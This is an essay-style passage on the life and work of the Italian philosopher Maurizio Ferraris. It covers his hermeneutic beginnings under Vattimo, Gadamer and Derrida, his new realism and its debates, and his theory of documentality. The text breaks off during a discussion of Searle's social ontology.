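# Maurizio Ferraris: life and work, from hermeneutics and Derrida to new realism and the philosophy of the web

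## Who is Maurizio Ferraris, and who taught him?

Maurizio Ferraris (born in Turin on 7 February 1956) is an Italian philosopher. He founded new realism, the view that much of reality does not depend on our concepts or interpretations, and devised documentality, the theory that debts, marriages and banknotes exist because people record their acts. He has written more than seventy books, according to *Maurizio Ferraris*, a profile by Labont, his research centre in Turin. People outside Italy read him mainly for his attack on postmodern philosophy, which he knew well because he had started out in it.

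Ferraris divides his work into three stages, a division Dal Sasso (2015) repeats in *Tra le parole e le cose*: aesthetics as a theory of sensibility, an ontology of nature (an account of what there is) based on the resistance of things to our thinking, and an ontology of society based on documents. This list covers his work only from the 1990s on. It leaves out some fifteen earlier years in which he wrote about Nietzsche, Proust, recent French thought and the theory of interpretation, mostly under the influence of three older men: Gianni Vattimo, Hans-Georg Gadamer and Jacques Derrida. Andina and Barbero (2016), in *Ermeneutica, estetica, ontologia*, a volume of essays on him by colleagues and friends, include this earlier period and put hermeneutics first.

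### Vattimo and weak thought

Ferraris took his degree at the University of Turin in 1979 under Vattimo (1936–2023), the most famous Italian philosopher of his generation and later a member of the European Parliament. Vattimo had studied in Heidelberg in the 1960s and translated Gadamer's main book into Italian. Ferraris also went to Germany, a few years after graduating.

Vattimo's position is known as weak thought, after *Il pensiero debole*, an essay collection he edited with Pier Aldo Rovatti in 1983. Philosophers since Plato had looked for a foundation, something certain enough to settle every other question. Vattimo read Nietzsche and Heidegger as having shown that each of these foundations belonged to its time and place. He proposed to stop looking for one, and he thought this would make people freer, because those who claim to hold the final truth tend to impose it on everyone else.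 He also argued, as Fossati Levi reconstructs it in *Media hermeneutics*, a doctoral thesis comparing Vattimo and Ferraris, that the mass media multiplied the voices telling the story of the world, minorities appeared among them, and belief in a single history and a single truth broke down.

Ferraris, then twenty-seven, wrote one of the essays in the 1983 collection. It discussed the "school of suspicion", Paul Ricoeur's name for Marx, Nietzsche and Freud, who taught their readers to look behind a belief for the class interest, the will to power or the unconscious wish that produced it. Ferraris thought the school had become dated, because anyone who unmasks a belief assumes there is a truth behind it, and weak thought had given up that kind of foundation.

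His first books belong to the same intellectual world. *Differenze* (1981) introduced Italians to French philosophy after structuralism, covering Lyotard, Foucault, Lacan, Deleuze and, above all, Derrida. In *Tracce* (1983, "Traces") he took up the modern and postmodern forms of nihilism, Nietzsche's word for the condition in which the highest values have lost their authority. He later left these concerns behind but built his whole account of society on the idea of the trace. *La svolta testuale* (1984, "The Textual Turn") deals with deconstruction in Derrida, in Lyotard and among the Yale literary critics who had made it an American method. The title refers to a change in what philosophers studied. They had asked about the world, but now they asked about texts and read Plato with the tools they would use on a poem.

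*Ermeneutica di Proust* (1987) goes furthest in this direction. In it, Ferraris asked what truth in art could be. Andina and Barbero report that he found the answer in the canon, arguing that the great philosophical and literary texts establish a world that did not exist before them. He never wholly gave up this view. He later made a very similar claim about contracts and promises, but denied that it applied to mountains. Palma (2024), in *L'ermeneutica proustiana di Maurizio Ferraris*, returns to the Proust book for its treatment of memory.

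### Gadamer and the history of hermeneutics

Ferraris taught at Macerata in 1982 and 1983 and moved to Trieste in 1984. During these years he also helped edit the magazine *Alfabeta* and stayed in Heidelberg several times, where he got to know Gadamer (1900–2002) and began to work seriously on hermeneutics.

Hermeneutics started as a craft, with separate rules for judges interpreting unclear statutes and preachers interpreting obscure verses. In the early nineteenth century, Friedrich Schleiermacher turned these rules into a general art of understanding. Heidegger then moved the subject from texts to life. In *Being and Time* (1927), he argued that understanding is the way human beings exist at all, and that we take a hammer as a thing for hammering long before we have a theory of it. Building on Heidegger, Gadamer argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that readers always come to a text with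 expectations handed down by a tradition. They try these expectations on the text, adjust those that fail and read on, with no point outside this process from which to check the result. Gadamer summed up the view in a sentence that Ferraris has quoted against him ever since: "being that can be understood is language."

Ferraris's *Storia dell'ermeneutica* (1988; published in English as *History of Hermeneutics* in 1996) traces hermeneutics from the Greeks to the late twentieth century. Much of its value lies in the scholarship, but it also matters for his later work because it shows how a method for interpreting difficult passages grew into a doctrine about everything. Readers can question whether that last step was justified, since a method for obscure passages makes sense only if other passages are clear.

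Ferraris began to criticise the hermeneutic tradition almost as soon as he had finished writing its history. His afterword to a lecture by Heidegger, published in 1990, used French arguments against the German school. The dispute was about letter and spirit. Interpreters usually rank the spirit (the thought, the intention) above the letter (the marks, the rules, the paperwork), which they treat as only a means of conveying it. Ferraris came to think that inscriptions come first and that thought and will grow out of them. Fossati Levi traces this reversal to Derrida, and is surely right.

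Ferraris's tone cooled as well. In a later lecture, *Reconstruir la deconstrucción*, Ferraris (2016) took up Jürgen Habermas's remark that Gadamer had urbanised the Heideggerian province. He commented sharply that Heidegger, who had given the notorious rector's address of 1933, needed an elegant pupil to make him acceptable in a post-war Europe little inclined to forget.

### What "studied with Derrida" means

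Jacques Derrida (1930–2004) is the teacher most often named alongside Ferraris, and the one whose role is hardest to establish. The European Graduate School, where Ferraris also teaches, says in its profile *Maurizio Ferraris* that he studied under Derrida's supervision at the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales in Paris. Much of that profile matches Labont's word for word, but the sentence about supervision does not. Labont mentions the École only as a place where Ferraris has been a visiting professor.

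The dates make it unlikely that Derrida formally supervised Ferraris. Pecoraro and Grasset (2018), in *Sexo, política e desconstrução*, print two memoirs of Derrida by Ferraris, one of which notes that the École elected Derrida only in 1983. By then Ferraris had held his degree for four years and was teaching in Italian universities. He first read Derrida in 1976, when he came across *Writing and Difference* more or less by chance. In July 1981 Derrida wrote to thank him for an article in a special issue of the journal *Nuova Corrente*, and praised his plain way of writing. A working relationship followed, and then a friendship. Ferraris describes attending Derrida's last seminars at the École, in 2001 and 2002, when Ferraris was a full professor in his mid-forties. He may have sat in on others earlier. It is fair to say that he "studied with Derrida" if that means two decades of reading,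 letters and conversation rather than formal supervision.

From Derrida, Ferraris learned deconstruction, a way of reading that shows how a text depends on something it tries to exclude or rank lower. The standard example is writing, which philosophers had long ranked below speech because a speaker is present to say what he means, while a written page can still be understood after its author has left or died. Derrida replied that spoken words work like this too, since a word means something only because others can repeat it in other places, without the first speaker. He concluded that the supposed defect of writing is a condition of speech as well. He used the term "trace" for a mark that outlasts the act of making it.

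Ferraris took from Derrida an interest in how things last, whereas many of Derrida's other followers took a licence to dissolve them. He thought Derrida's basic problem was preservation, because the presence of a friend, or of an idea in someone's mind, passes, and people write to keep it. He saw the same concern in Derrida's life. In *Su due diversi Derrida*, an interview with the philosopher Leonardo Caffo, Ferraris describes Derrida's garden as an archive, with a shed for all the manuscripts Derrida had written or received, Christmas trees replanted after use, and the graves of the family's cats. Ferraris once told Derrida that animals do not speak but do write, in the sense that they leave traces, and Derrida agreed entirely.

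Derrida's imitators were a problem from the start. Ferraris recalls losing patience at a seminar in Trieste in the mid-1980s with students and colleagues who had adopted Derrida's mannerisms. He told them that a true disciple of Derrida would not sound like him at all, and would use Aristotle to deconstruct instead of deconstructing Aristotle. He also remembers an American colleague who wrote to announce plans to spend the summer indoors, "deconstructing everybody".

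His disagreement with Derrida centres on one line, "there is nothing outside the text". Ferraris thought it exaggerated in the same way as Gadamer's sentence about language and Lacan's claim that the unconscious is structured like a language. Derrida's defenders answer that he meant only that nothing has meaning apart from a context, a much milder thesis, and Derrida did explain the line that way. Ferraris's case against the line depends on reading it in the stronger sense.

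A second difficulty was where deconstruction leads. Derrida liked to bring an argument to an aporia, a point at which neither way forward is open. He would say that deconstruction was not simply negative, and then that it was not a reconstruction either. Ferraris thinks an heir can respond in three ways. He can repeat the aporia, which is legitimate but treats Derrida's work as scripture. He can treat it as irony or scepticism, as Richard Rorty and the weak thinkers did, which Ferraris considers as far from Derrida as one can get. Or he can take deconstruction to be a kind of rebuilding with the demolished material. Ferraris chose the third, with some support from *Psyché*, where Derrida wrote that deconstructions would be weak if they did not construct. Ferraris also quotes evidence against this view, a 2000 interview in which Derrida flatly rejected the picture of a demolition followed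 by a rebuilding. His choice is therefore more a decision about what to do with Derrida than an interpretation of him, and he presents it as such. He argues that nobody can stay in a dead end for long in life, and that one has to run the risk of being wrong. That phrase is the title of the memoir, which also appeared in French in Quadranti's *J.Derrida et la (dé)construction (2004-2014)* (2014).

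### A Taste for the Secret

Ferraris and Derrida made one book together. It grew out of conversations that began, as Ferraris remembers it, in June 1993, in Derrida's garden, over anisette and pistachios. The Italian publisher Laterza brought it out in 1997 as *Il gusto del segreto*, and Giacomo Donis's English translation followed in 2001. The French original went unpublished because Laterza's contract required the Paris house Seuil as co-publisher and the two sides never reached terms. After a while both authors forgot about the book. Ferraris lost the copy with Derrida's handwritten corrections, and his floppy disk became unreadable. Derrida had kept his own copy, which his biographer Benoît Peeters found in an archive at Caen. Peeters quoted from it in 2010, when the book was still unavailable in French.

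In *A Taste for the Secret* (Ferraris and Derrida, 2001), Derrida answers questions first from Ferraris and later from Vattimo, so the book brings together two of Ferraris's three teachers. The dialogues cover the main themes of Derrida's work, which according to the publisher's summary include genesis, justice, authorship and death. These themes share a concern with singularity, meaning whatever in a person or a moment no general description can capture. The secret of the title is an example. Derrida means something that nobody can make fully public, rather than a piece of information that somebody is hiding. He defends it on political grounds, arguing that a state that demanded everything in the open would be totalitarian.

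Ferraris wrote the second half of *A taste for the secret* (Derrida and Ferraris, 2001), an essay called "What is There?". Its short chapters run from "Index", "Thing" and "This" through "Writing", "Tabula" and "Geometry" to "Absolute". In them he asks how the general conditions of knowledge come to be inscribed in particular, physical things, that is, how pointing at this thing here, or making a mark on a tablet, can give rise to a concept. He stays close to Derrida and also discusses Plato, Aristotle, Kant and Hegel, but by asking what there is, he has started to move away from texts.

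In the same year Ferraris published *Estetica razionale*, in which he explained how far he had moved from the tradition that had formed him. In 2001 he finished *Il mondo esterno*, a still more openly realist book, and posted it to Derrida without a dedication because he could not think what to write. That autumn, outside the lecture hall before the first seminar of the year, Derrida took the book out of his bag and asked him for one. They were planning a second volume of conversations, about the mobile phone, when Derrida died on 9 October 2004. Ten years later, in *Et nunc manet in te*, Ferraris (2014) described everything he had done since as going against one Derrida in the name of another.

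### The Turin chair and the seventieth birthday

By then Ferraris had been back in Turin for some time. The university appointed him full professor of aesthetics in 1995. In May of that year he was still travelling from Heidelberg, where he was no longer studying hermeneutics but the "analogue of reason". Leibniz used this term for the perception and memory by which animals, and people most of the time, find their way around without concepts. In 1999 Ferraris founded Labont and moved to theoretical philosophy, the Italian name for the chair that covers metaphysics and the theory of knowledge. From 1998 to 2004 he also directed a programme at the Collège international de philosophie in Paris. Johan & Levi's *Maurizio Ferraris*, an undated publisher's biography, also lists a term as Turin's deputy rector for humanities research.

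Ferraris turned seventy in February 2026. Later that month, the Catholic University of the Sacred Heart's *What it means to think in the age of AI* (2026), an announcement of a book presentation in Milan, still gave his affiliation as the University of Turin, as did Labont's *The Sensible (Re)Turn* (2026), the programme for a workshop on 14 April. On 7 May, friends and colleagues held a day of talks about his work at the Circolo dei lettori in Turin, organised by Tiziana Andina, Carola Barbero and others. The programme (Labont, 2026) lists the novelist Alessandro Baricco first, and the other speakers include the philosophers Roberto Esposito, Diego Marconi and Jocelyn Benoist. The mathematician Piergiorgio Odifreddi's talk was titled "Welcome back, Kant", after Ferraris's book *Goodbye Kant!*, and the architect Giovanni Durbiano's was presented as instructions for the use of Ferraris. The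 University of Malta's *Labont International Seminar* (2026), a notice for a lecture on 6 May, mentions a festschrift in Ferraris's honour and lists him among those giving the opening greetings.

No announcement of his retirement or emeritus title has come to light. His name is on the poster for Turin's emeritus ceremony of June 2023, Università di Torino's *Festa della Conoscenza* (2023), because he was giving the lecture, as a serving teacher of theoretical philosophy. Italian full professors normally retire at the end of the academic year in which they turn seventy, in his case the autumn of 2026. He may well have left the chair since, and the notices from that spring are the last dated evidence that he was a professor at Turin.

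## Why did he turn to realism, and what does new realism claim?

Around 1990 Ferraris was defending the letter, the written mark, against Heidegger and Gadamer. Over the next few years he extended this defence to things, starting with the senses. If all the being we can understand is language, then whatever we see or touch must already be a product of our concepts, and perception has no independence from them. In *A Brief History of New Realism*, Ferraris recalls that perception was almost unmentionable in the circles he came from.

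Ferraris says that Vattimo asked him "Chi te lo fa fare?", roughly "Why put yourself through it?" He has given two reasons for turning to realism. The first concerns perception. In *Percezione*, Ferraris (2012) notes that his turn came in the same years as that of the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who announced his own return to realism in lectures at Columbia University in March 1994. The second is political: he saw postmodern philosophy turning into populism and wanted no part in it. In *Nuovo realismo FAQ*, Ferraris (2011) explains that his earlier books had argued the theory, but that his basic motive was ethical. That may be true, but he wrote this in Silvio Berlusconi's last months as prime minister, and it is hard to know how much politics mattered to him in the early 1990s.

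### Perception, Bozzi and Kant

In *Estetica razionale* (1997), Ferraris returned aesthetics to its Greek root, *aisthesis*, or sensation, and treated it as a theory of perception rather than of art. Philosophers who defend the senses generally praise them as a source of knowledge, but Ferraris valued them because they sometimes conflict with what we know. A straight stick in water looks bent even to someone who has learned enough optics to know that it is straight. So our concepts do not control all of our experience.

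He owed much of this to Paolo Bozzi (1930–2003), the author of *Fisica ingenua* (1990, "Naive Physics") and a psychologist in the Gestalt tradition, which studies how people perceive organised wholes. Ferraris likes to quote a passage in which Bozzi describes sitting half asleep by a stove while a professor explains that everything is mind. Bozzi accepts that his memories are part of the mind, but he doubts that his hands are and finds it implausible that the desk is.

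Psychologists in this tradition warn against the "stimulus error", which means giving an explanation when someone has asked for a description. Ask people with their eyes shut what they see, and they answer "nothing" or "black", although they are seeing glimmers and patches of light. They are reporting a theory, in which the eye is a camera with its shutter closed. Ferraris thinks philosophers make this mistake when they claim that people with different theories see different worlds. He offers a misprint as proof: a reader who meets the word "rapresentational" thinks "representational" but sees the error. (Proofreaders may find this optimistic.)

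In *Goodbye Kant!* (2004), Ferraris traced the confusion between what exists and what we know to Immanuel Kant. In *New Realism*, a summary of his position for English readers, he sets out what he calls the transcendental fallacy. Kant accepts that all knowledge begins with experience, and agrees with the empiricists that experience is uncertain, since no number of sunrises guarantees the next. To make knowledge secure, he asks how things must be made if we are to know them, instead of how they are in themselves. He answers that the mind brings its own forms and categories to experience, with mathematics as the model of certainty. This makes physics secure, but in Ferraris's view it also means that nobody can any longer distinguish the fact that something exists from the fact that we know it.

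Kant would have disputed this account of his views. In 1755 he had written a history of how the planets formed, long before there was anyone to observe them, and he always maintained that there was a "thing in itself", a reality beyond our knowledge. Ferraris concedes that this partly excuses him, and puts more blame on the successors who dropped the thing in itself. But Kant did hold that space and time belong to our way of perceiving and would vanish with it, so a realist can reasonably ask what it means to say that dinosaurs lived somewhere, at some time, before us.

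### The slipper on the carpet

New realism rests on a distinction between ontology, which Ferraris defines as what there is, and epistemology, which is what we know or think we know about it. He uses *Tyrannosaurus rex* to test the distinction against the American pragmatist Richard Rorty, who had suggested that things depend on us "representationally", through the vocabulary we use for them. Ferraris argues that this is true but trivial if it means only that the name "Tyrannosaurus rex" would not exist without people. If it means even slightly more, the animal's existence depends on ours, and since we did not exist when it was alive, it would have both existed and not existed.

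Ferraris (2013), in *On New Realism*, uses the example "on 17 September 1873 Bismarck had a cold". Whether Bismarck had a cold did not depend on anyone's opinion, but only minds can state and understand the sentence. Ferraris can therefore allow that truths presuppose people while denying that the facts behind them generally do.

For Ferraris, the mark of what exists is that it is unamendable, meaning that we cannot correct it merely by thinking about it differently. *Il manifesto del nuovo realismo di Maurizio Ferraris*, Cingoli's chapter-by-chapter review, quotes Ferraris's favourite illustration. We need language, schemes and categories to know that water is H₂O, but water was H₂O before chemistry existed, and it wets people who have never heard of hydrogen. Someone who is wet cannot get dry by reflecting that hydrogen and oxygen are not themselves wet.

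Ferraris takes this further with the slipper experiment in *Il mondo esterno* (2001). A man asks a friend to pass him a slipper lying on a carpet, and the friend does, though the two may have quite different ideas about slippers. He sends his dog for it, and the dog brings it without any notion of footwear. A worm crawling across the carpet goes round the slipper or over it. An ivy plant, which has no perceptions at all, does the same, only more slowly. Ferraris's point is that they all have to deal with the same obstacle in the same place, even if the man, the dog and the worm see the world differently. If each had built the slipper out of its own concepts, the match would be a miracle. The simplest explanation is that something was already there, with a shape of its own.

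This is a good argument against anyone who thinks concepts alone shape what we encounter, but it is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. A Kantian can reply that a human being has described the whole scene, including the worm, in human terms. Finally, Ferraris removes every observer and says that if the slipper is really there, it must be there when nobody sees it. That is surely right, but the argument depends on the assumption that the slipper is really there.

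Unamendability also has a limit. A straight stick in water looks bent, and we can no more correct that appearance than we can the wetness of water. Ferraris accepts this and denies that reality coincides with what the senses deliver. We did not make up at will what resists us, then, but we may still be quite wrong about what it is.

He also applies the idea beyond perception. The past is the clearest example, because no one can undo it. In the FAQ, he describes how a thief at Rome's Termini station took his bag, which held his computer, backup disk, keys, passport and a heavily annotated copy of a book called *Per la verità* ("For Truth"). No interpretation could bring these back, or take away the computer he still had at home and the copy of his files online.

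### The manifesto

Ferraris dates new realism to half past one on 23 June 2011, when he was having lunch at Al Vinacciolo, a restaurant in Naples, with the young German philosopher Markus Gabriel. Gabriel was planning a large conference in Bonn, and Ferraris suggested "New Realism" as its title. On 8 August 2011 *la Repubblica* printed his article announcing the conference and setting out the position. He imitated the opening of the *Communist Manifesto*, with its spectre haunting Europe, and later explained that Marx and Engels had not claimed to invent communism, only to observe that there were many communists. The name was not new either, since six American philosophers had called themselves new realists a century earlier, though they had been largely forgotten.

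Conferences followed in New York on 7 November, in Turin on 5 December, and in Bonn from 26 to 28 March 2012. Laterza published the short book *Manifesto del nuovo realismo* in 2012, and SUNY Press published Sarah De Sanctis's English translation, *Manifesto of New Realism* (Ferraris, 2014). By Ferraris's count, the debate produced 166 contributions in 2011 and 680 in 2012. *Il caso Nuovo Realismo* (Scarpa, 2013) used the debate as the corpus for a linguistic study of how people argue in public.

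In the book, Ferraris accuses postmodern thinkers of three errors and proposes a remedy for each. The fallacy of being-knowledge confuses ontology with epistemology, and the remedy is to keep them apart. The fallacy of ascertainment-acceptance is the belief that establishing how things are means approving of them. Ferraris replies that doctors diagnose diseases in order to cure them, and that criticism likewise starts from realism. The fallacy of knowledge-power, which he associates with the early Foucault, is the belief that all knowledge is disguised domination. He responds by calling for a return to the Enlightenment and its confidence that knowledge can free people.

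Ferraris accepts that many things are socially constructed. Mortgages, divorces and Nobel prizes exist only because people have certain concepts, so a beaver never encounters them, though it has to deal with lakes and mountains. He even offers constructionists a "treaty of perpetual peace", under which they would keep their claim that the social world is constructed and give up the same claim about the natural world.

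Ferraris's political criticism of postmodernism drew the most attention. Postmodern philosophers had adopted Nietzsche's line that there are no facts, only interpretations, and hoped it would free people from authority. Ferraris argued that it had instead benefited those who controlled television stations and armies. His main examples were Berlusconi's Italy and the invasion of Iraq, which the US government justified with weapons that did not exist. He also quotes an adviser to George W. Bush who boasted to a journalist that America was an empire now and created its own reality. He recalls that on 18 January 2003 Italy's justice minister, Roberto Castelli, said as he left the Milan courthouse that justice should "accept the challenge of postmodernity".

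These quotations do not show that philosophy caused anything, and politicians already lied before Nietzsche. Ferraris makes a more careful claim in the FAQ. He grants that a doctrine against truth would probably not lead to many more abuses, but argues that it would leave victims unable to complain, because they would have to say that something happened. This claim does not depend on philosophy having influenced Berlusconi, so it is much harder to dismiss.

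### Vattimo's reply

Vattimo answered within days. *Conseguenze del postmoderno* (Ferraris and Vattimo 2012) gives the full text of their August 2011 exchange, which *la Repubblica* had printed in shortened form. Vattimo argues that facts never present themselves, because someone always picks them out from countless others and states them. Someone who remarks that it is raining, for example, leaves out the time of day and the death of their aunt. He agrees with Ferraris that the hopes of postmodernism came to nothing, but he blames powerful interests, not the philosophy, because those interests prevented the new media from bringing the freedom he had expected. He also denies that any populist ever preached that there are only interpretations. Populists, he says, talk constantly about hard facts and economic laws.

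Ferraris replies that someone has to state a truth, but stating it is not the same as making it, which is why he goes to a doctor and not a shaman when he is ill. He was writing on 15 August, the anniversary of the 1977 escape of Herbert Kappler, the SS officer responsible for the Ardeatine massacre, from a military hospital in Rome. He warns that people who start asking "who can prove it?" about the escape will soon ask it about the massacre, and then about the Holocaust. Populists, he adds, practise the primacy of interpretation whether or not they preach it. Vattimo says that exposing Berlusconi's lies takes "comrades", people who share one's projects. In response, Ferraris recalls a story that a certain man had been the driver of the former prime minister Bettino Craxi, which was refuted simply by a denial from Craxi's son.

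Neither man comes out of the exchange well. Vattimo brings up Israel's use of the Holocaust, Ferraris brings up Hitler repeatedly, and each accuses the other of keeping bad company. Vattimo is happy to agree with Bush about the rain, or about the engine of the plane he is flying in, but he doubts that inspecting facts will tell us where to steer a society or whether to let a patient die who asks to. Ferraris replies, correctly, that he has never tried to draw morals from nature, but this doesn't fully answer Vattimo's point. In a separate reply in *Realism in Two Pieces*, Vattimo replaces "truth" with "reality" in the Gospel's promise that the truth will set you free, and asks whether realists aren't simply people who have stopped fighting. The comparison with diagnosis is enough to answer that question.

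Gaetano Chiurazzi, who introduced the full exchange, makes a subtler objection. He accepts that media populism is a fact, but argues that saying it refutes a philosophy is an interpretation. Defenders of modernity treated Auschwitz as a perversion of their project, and Vattimo treats Berlusconi the same way. Ferraris therefore needs to support his appeal to historical events with an argument about what such events can prove.

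Other critics objected to the terminology. Feis (2012), in *Oggetti, non domande*, complains that Ferraris's definition of ontology is not neutral, because philosophers often use the word for an inquiry into what exists, and an inquiry is already a kind of knowledge. Ferraris had anticipated this objection in the Manifesto, where he calls it indisputable that ontology is also a discourse and says that its job is then to mark how what there is differs from what we know. The answer is fair, but it turns a discovery about the world into a rule for talking about it. Carlo Sini, a philosopher in Milan, responded with "All bullshit", but later apologised.

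### Did anyone deny the mountains?

Many readers had the simpler complaint that no philosopher had ever doubted the existence of mountains. A reviewer in l'Unità (2011) thought Ferraris was right to attack the view he described, but wondered whether it was hermeneutics or only a much weakened version of it. In an interview with the philosopher Peter Gratton, Ferraris said that people once took everything to be socially constructed, "including lakes and mountains".

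Ferraris has some evidence that people hold the views he attacks. The French sociologist Bruno Latour suggested that Ramses II could not have died of tuberculosis, since Robert Koch only identified the bacillus in 1882. As late as 2015, the philosopher Massimo Cacciari argued against the new realists that there is no subject and no object, only the relation between them, and appealed to modern physics for support. Ferraris answered that this is like saying there is no left hand and no right hand, only two hands joined in prayer. He added that if observation altered objects of every size, shops could throw away their scales.

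The other philosophers Ferraris cites support him less. He cites Heidegger's statement that Newton's laws were neither true nor false before Newton, but in the same passage, which Ferraris quotes in a footnote, Heidegger adds that the things Newton uncovered were there before him. Rorty's "representational" dependence was meant to leave things causally independent, and Vattimo agreed about the rain. The critics are therefore right about the bare existence of mountains. Ferraris partly admits this, since the FAQ names his target as constructionism, not the idealism of Berkeley, for whom things exist only in minds.

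Ferraris's real disagreement with many of the philosophers he attacks is about structure. They would grant that something exists without us, but they think of it as dough that our concepts cut into shapes. Ferraris holds that the world already has a structure of its own, at least in part, and that our concepts often have to follow divisions we did not make. The worm and the slipper illustrate this better than a mountain does, because where one mountain stops and the next begins does seem to be partly up to us.

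Hermeneutics may be compatible with realism. In *Realist Hermeneutics*, Harmon accuses Ferraris of assuming that any philosophy that gives interpretation a large place must be anti-realist. He offers Luigi Pareyson, Vattimo's teacher in Turin, as a counterexample. For Pareyson, interpretation is how people take part in a truth that none of them can exhaust. Ferraris has objected that Pareyson's truth involves no objects or individuals, apart from a Being that turns out to be God. That is an objection to Pareyson's theology, and a less religious version of his view might avoid it.

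### From resistance to positive realism

From about 2013 Ferraris added what he calls positive realism, the view that things offer possibilities as well as obstacles. He calls these possibilities "affordances", a term he took from the American psychologist James J. Gibson. A cave can shelter a bear, a bat or a person because it is hollow and dry, whatever any of them thinks of it. Infants pick out separate objects before they can speak, which suggests that objects don't depend on concepts.

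Ferraris concludes that thought emerged from the world through evolution, like photosynthesis or digestion, whereas constructivists start with the mind and derive the world from it. Since thought developed among real things, we should expect it to get them right often. In *Transcendental Realism*, he describes his opponents as people who make knowledge the condition of what exists, while he makes reality the condition of knowledge.

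Ferraris extends this to ethics, less successfully. He imagines a scientist stimulating brains in a vat so that they seem to betray friends or die for freedom. He thinks these are only representations of moral acts, and concludes that morality needs a world of real objects. Many people will share the intuition. But his further claim that fact itself is the highest value is much too hasty, because real things can also serve bad ends, as a cave does when it shelters kidnappers instead of bears.

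The idea of affordances also separates Ferraris from Gabriel. For Gabriel, to exist is to appear in a "field of sense", a domain in which things show up in some definite way, as numbers do in arithmetic or witches in *Faust*. For Ferraris, to exist is to resist in an environment. He fears that Gabriel has made existence depend on meaning, when much of what exists has none. The Holocaust, for example, can seem utterly senseless, yet it happened. Gabriel can reply that his "sense" comes from the logician Gottlob Frege and covers the ways in which objects present themselves, whether or not anyone finds them meaningful. Both definitions have awkward cases. Gabriel has to say that witches exist, at least in stories. Ferraris believes in numbers, which he places outside space and time, and it is not obvious what environment they resist in. He says that resistance is the central meaning of existence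 and that other cases are nearer to it or further from it. This seems sensible, but it is a looser claim than saying that to exist is to resist.

Ferraris differs partly in temperament from the speculative realists, a group that first met at Goldsmiths College in London in 2007. In *After Finitude* (2006), Quentin Meillassoux argued that philosophers since Kant had trapped themselves in "correlationism", the doctrine that we can never reach the world apart from its relation to thought. Ferraris cites the book for his own argument from the time before humans existed, but he thinks Meillassoux is too lenient on modern philosophers, because they went beyond relating the object to the subject and made it the subject's product. Meillassoux also relies on mathematics to describe the world without us, while Ferraris starts from everyday objects such as slippers and sticks. Ferraris is closest to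 Graham Harman, an American who holds that objects of every kind have a reality of their own, and who has credited him with making the realist turn at an "earlier and lonelier date" than the rest.

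## How did a theory of documents become a philosophy of the web and of AI?

New realism accepted that constructionism holds for mortgages, divorces and banknotes, so Ferraris still had to explain what such things are. He had started six years before the manifesto, in *Dove sei?* (2005), a book about the mobile phone. Its title, "Where are you?", is the question callers ask when someone answers a mobile, which they didn't need to ask when telephones were fixed to the wall.

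Ferraris (2014) argues in *Where Are You?*, the English edition, that mobile phones are not very good for speaking and are most useful as writing machines, for text messages, e-mail and archives of every kind. He was right, and he first published the argument two years before the iPhone came out, when most people expected mobiles to be used mainly for talking.

His interest in the prediction was philosophical. Unlike speech, writing lasts, so people who carry a device for writing and storing can also use it to make whatever depends on writing, such as contracts and payments. He set out the full theory in *Documentalità* (2009; in English *Documentality*, 2012).

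### Object = inscribed act

Ferraris sorts objects into three kinds. Natural objects, such as mountains and lakes, exist in space and time whether or not anyone thinks about them. He includes chairs and screwdrivers in this group, although people make them. Ideal objects, such as numbers and theorems, also exist without us, but outside space and time. Social objects exist only if people believe in them, and they have a beginning and usually an end. In *Ontologia sociale e Documentalità*, Ferraris (2006) remarks that Pythagoras's theorem makes sense because it is eternal, while a promissory note makes sense because it eventually falls due.

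Social objects depend on people, but one person cannot change them at will. Someone who decides to go to the cinema can drop the plan without telling anybody, but once he has invited a friend, he needs an excuse. Saying "I promise" is not enough to make a promise. It also needs content and a date, though the date can be as vague as "sooner or later", as in a promise to give up smoking.

Ferraris's rule for social objects is "object = inscribed act". The act must involve at least two people and be recorded, whether on paper, in a computer file or only in their memories. He reached the rule by limiting Derrida's "there is nothing outside the text" to social objects, since he holds that mountains and numbers do exist outside the text.

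Ferraris drew on an old dispute between Derrida and John Searle over the work of the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. Austin had pointed out that some utterances do things instead of describing them, as "yes" does at a wedding. In a 1971 essay on Austin, Derrida added that such acts need a record, since a wedding without registers or witnesses would hardly produce a husband and wife. Searle, a former student of Austin's, thought Derrida had completely misunderstood Austin and wrote an irritated reply, which Derrida answered at great length. Ferraris thinks both men failed to see that Derrida's remark could be used to explain society.

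A social object needs a record, but in 2006 Ferraris denied that a record was enough. A fingerprint on a glass is only a trace until the police produce it in court or an official puts it in a passport. A typical document has a physical support, an inscription much smaller than the support, and a signature or a substitute such as a PIN. A few molecules of ink determine a banknote's value, so a large note can be worth less than a small one.

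### A debt, and what happens when everyone forgets it

Suppose that in March Bruno asks Anna for a loan, she hands him 500 euros, and he promises to repay her in June. The debt requires an act like this between two parties, so it would not exist if Bruno had only thought about borrowing the money. Once he signs a note, the debt continues to exist even when they are both asleep, and even if Bruno changes his mind about paying. Without a note, their memories of the promise serve as the record. Ferraris thinks it is fair to call a memory an inscription, since philosophers have always described the mind as a writing tablet.

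If the note burns, the memories are enough to keep the debt in existence, and if Bruno forgets, Anda can remind him. But if both forget and no bank statement survives, the debt is gone by Ferraris's rule. Ferraris (2018) accepts this consequence on a large scale, saying in *Constitutive Rules* that losing all documents and memories would end a financial crisis, and civilisation with it, but would not stop the rain.

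In *Documentalità*, Ferraris tests the idea on a wedding at which everyone present has Alzheimer's disease, in a world without writing. By the end of the ceremony the couple are married, but the next morning they wake up and wonder who they are. If there had been a certificate, he says, anyone who found it would have brought the marriage back, even after both spouses had died without ever knowing they were married.

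Forgione (2024), in *Language and deontology in social ontology*, uses this example against Ferraris. The two people became married as the last word of the ceremony ended, even if they forgot it a second later, so Forgione concludes that speech made the marriage and a certificate would only have been a trace of it. This is convincing about how a marriage begins, but it doesn't settle how one continues, which is what Ferraris most wants to explain.

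His realism makes the debt case even harder. He holds that nobody can undo the past, so it stays true that Bruno borrowed 500 euros in March. On his theory, only the obligation disappears. Many people will feel that Bruno still owes the money and is just lucky that nobody knows.

### Searle and the missing object

Ferraris developed the theory against Searle, who had written the most influential modern book on the subject, *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). Searle's formula is "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of coloured paper, for example, counts as a ten-euro note in Europe because of collective intentionality, the shared attitude "we accept that this is money". Searle imagines a tribe whose wall crumbles until only a line of stones is left, which the tribe and its neighbours still treat as a border. Ferraris objects that with the most famous wall of modern times, the one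 in Berlin, the border came before the wall.

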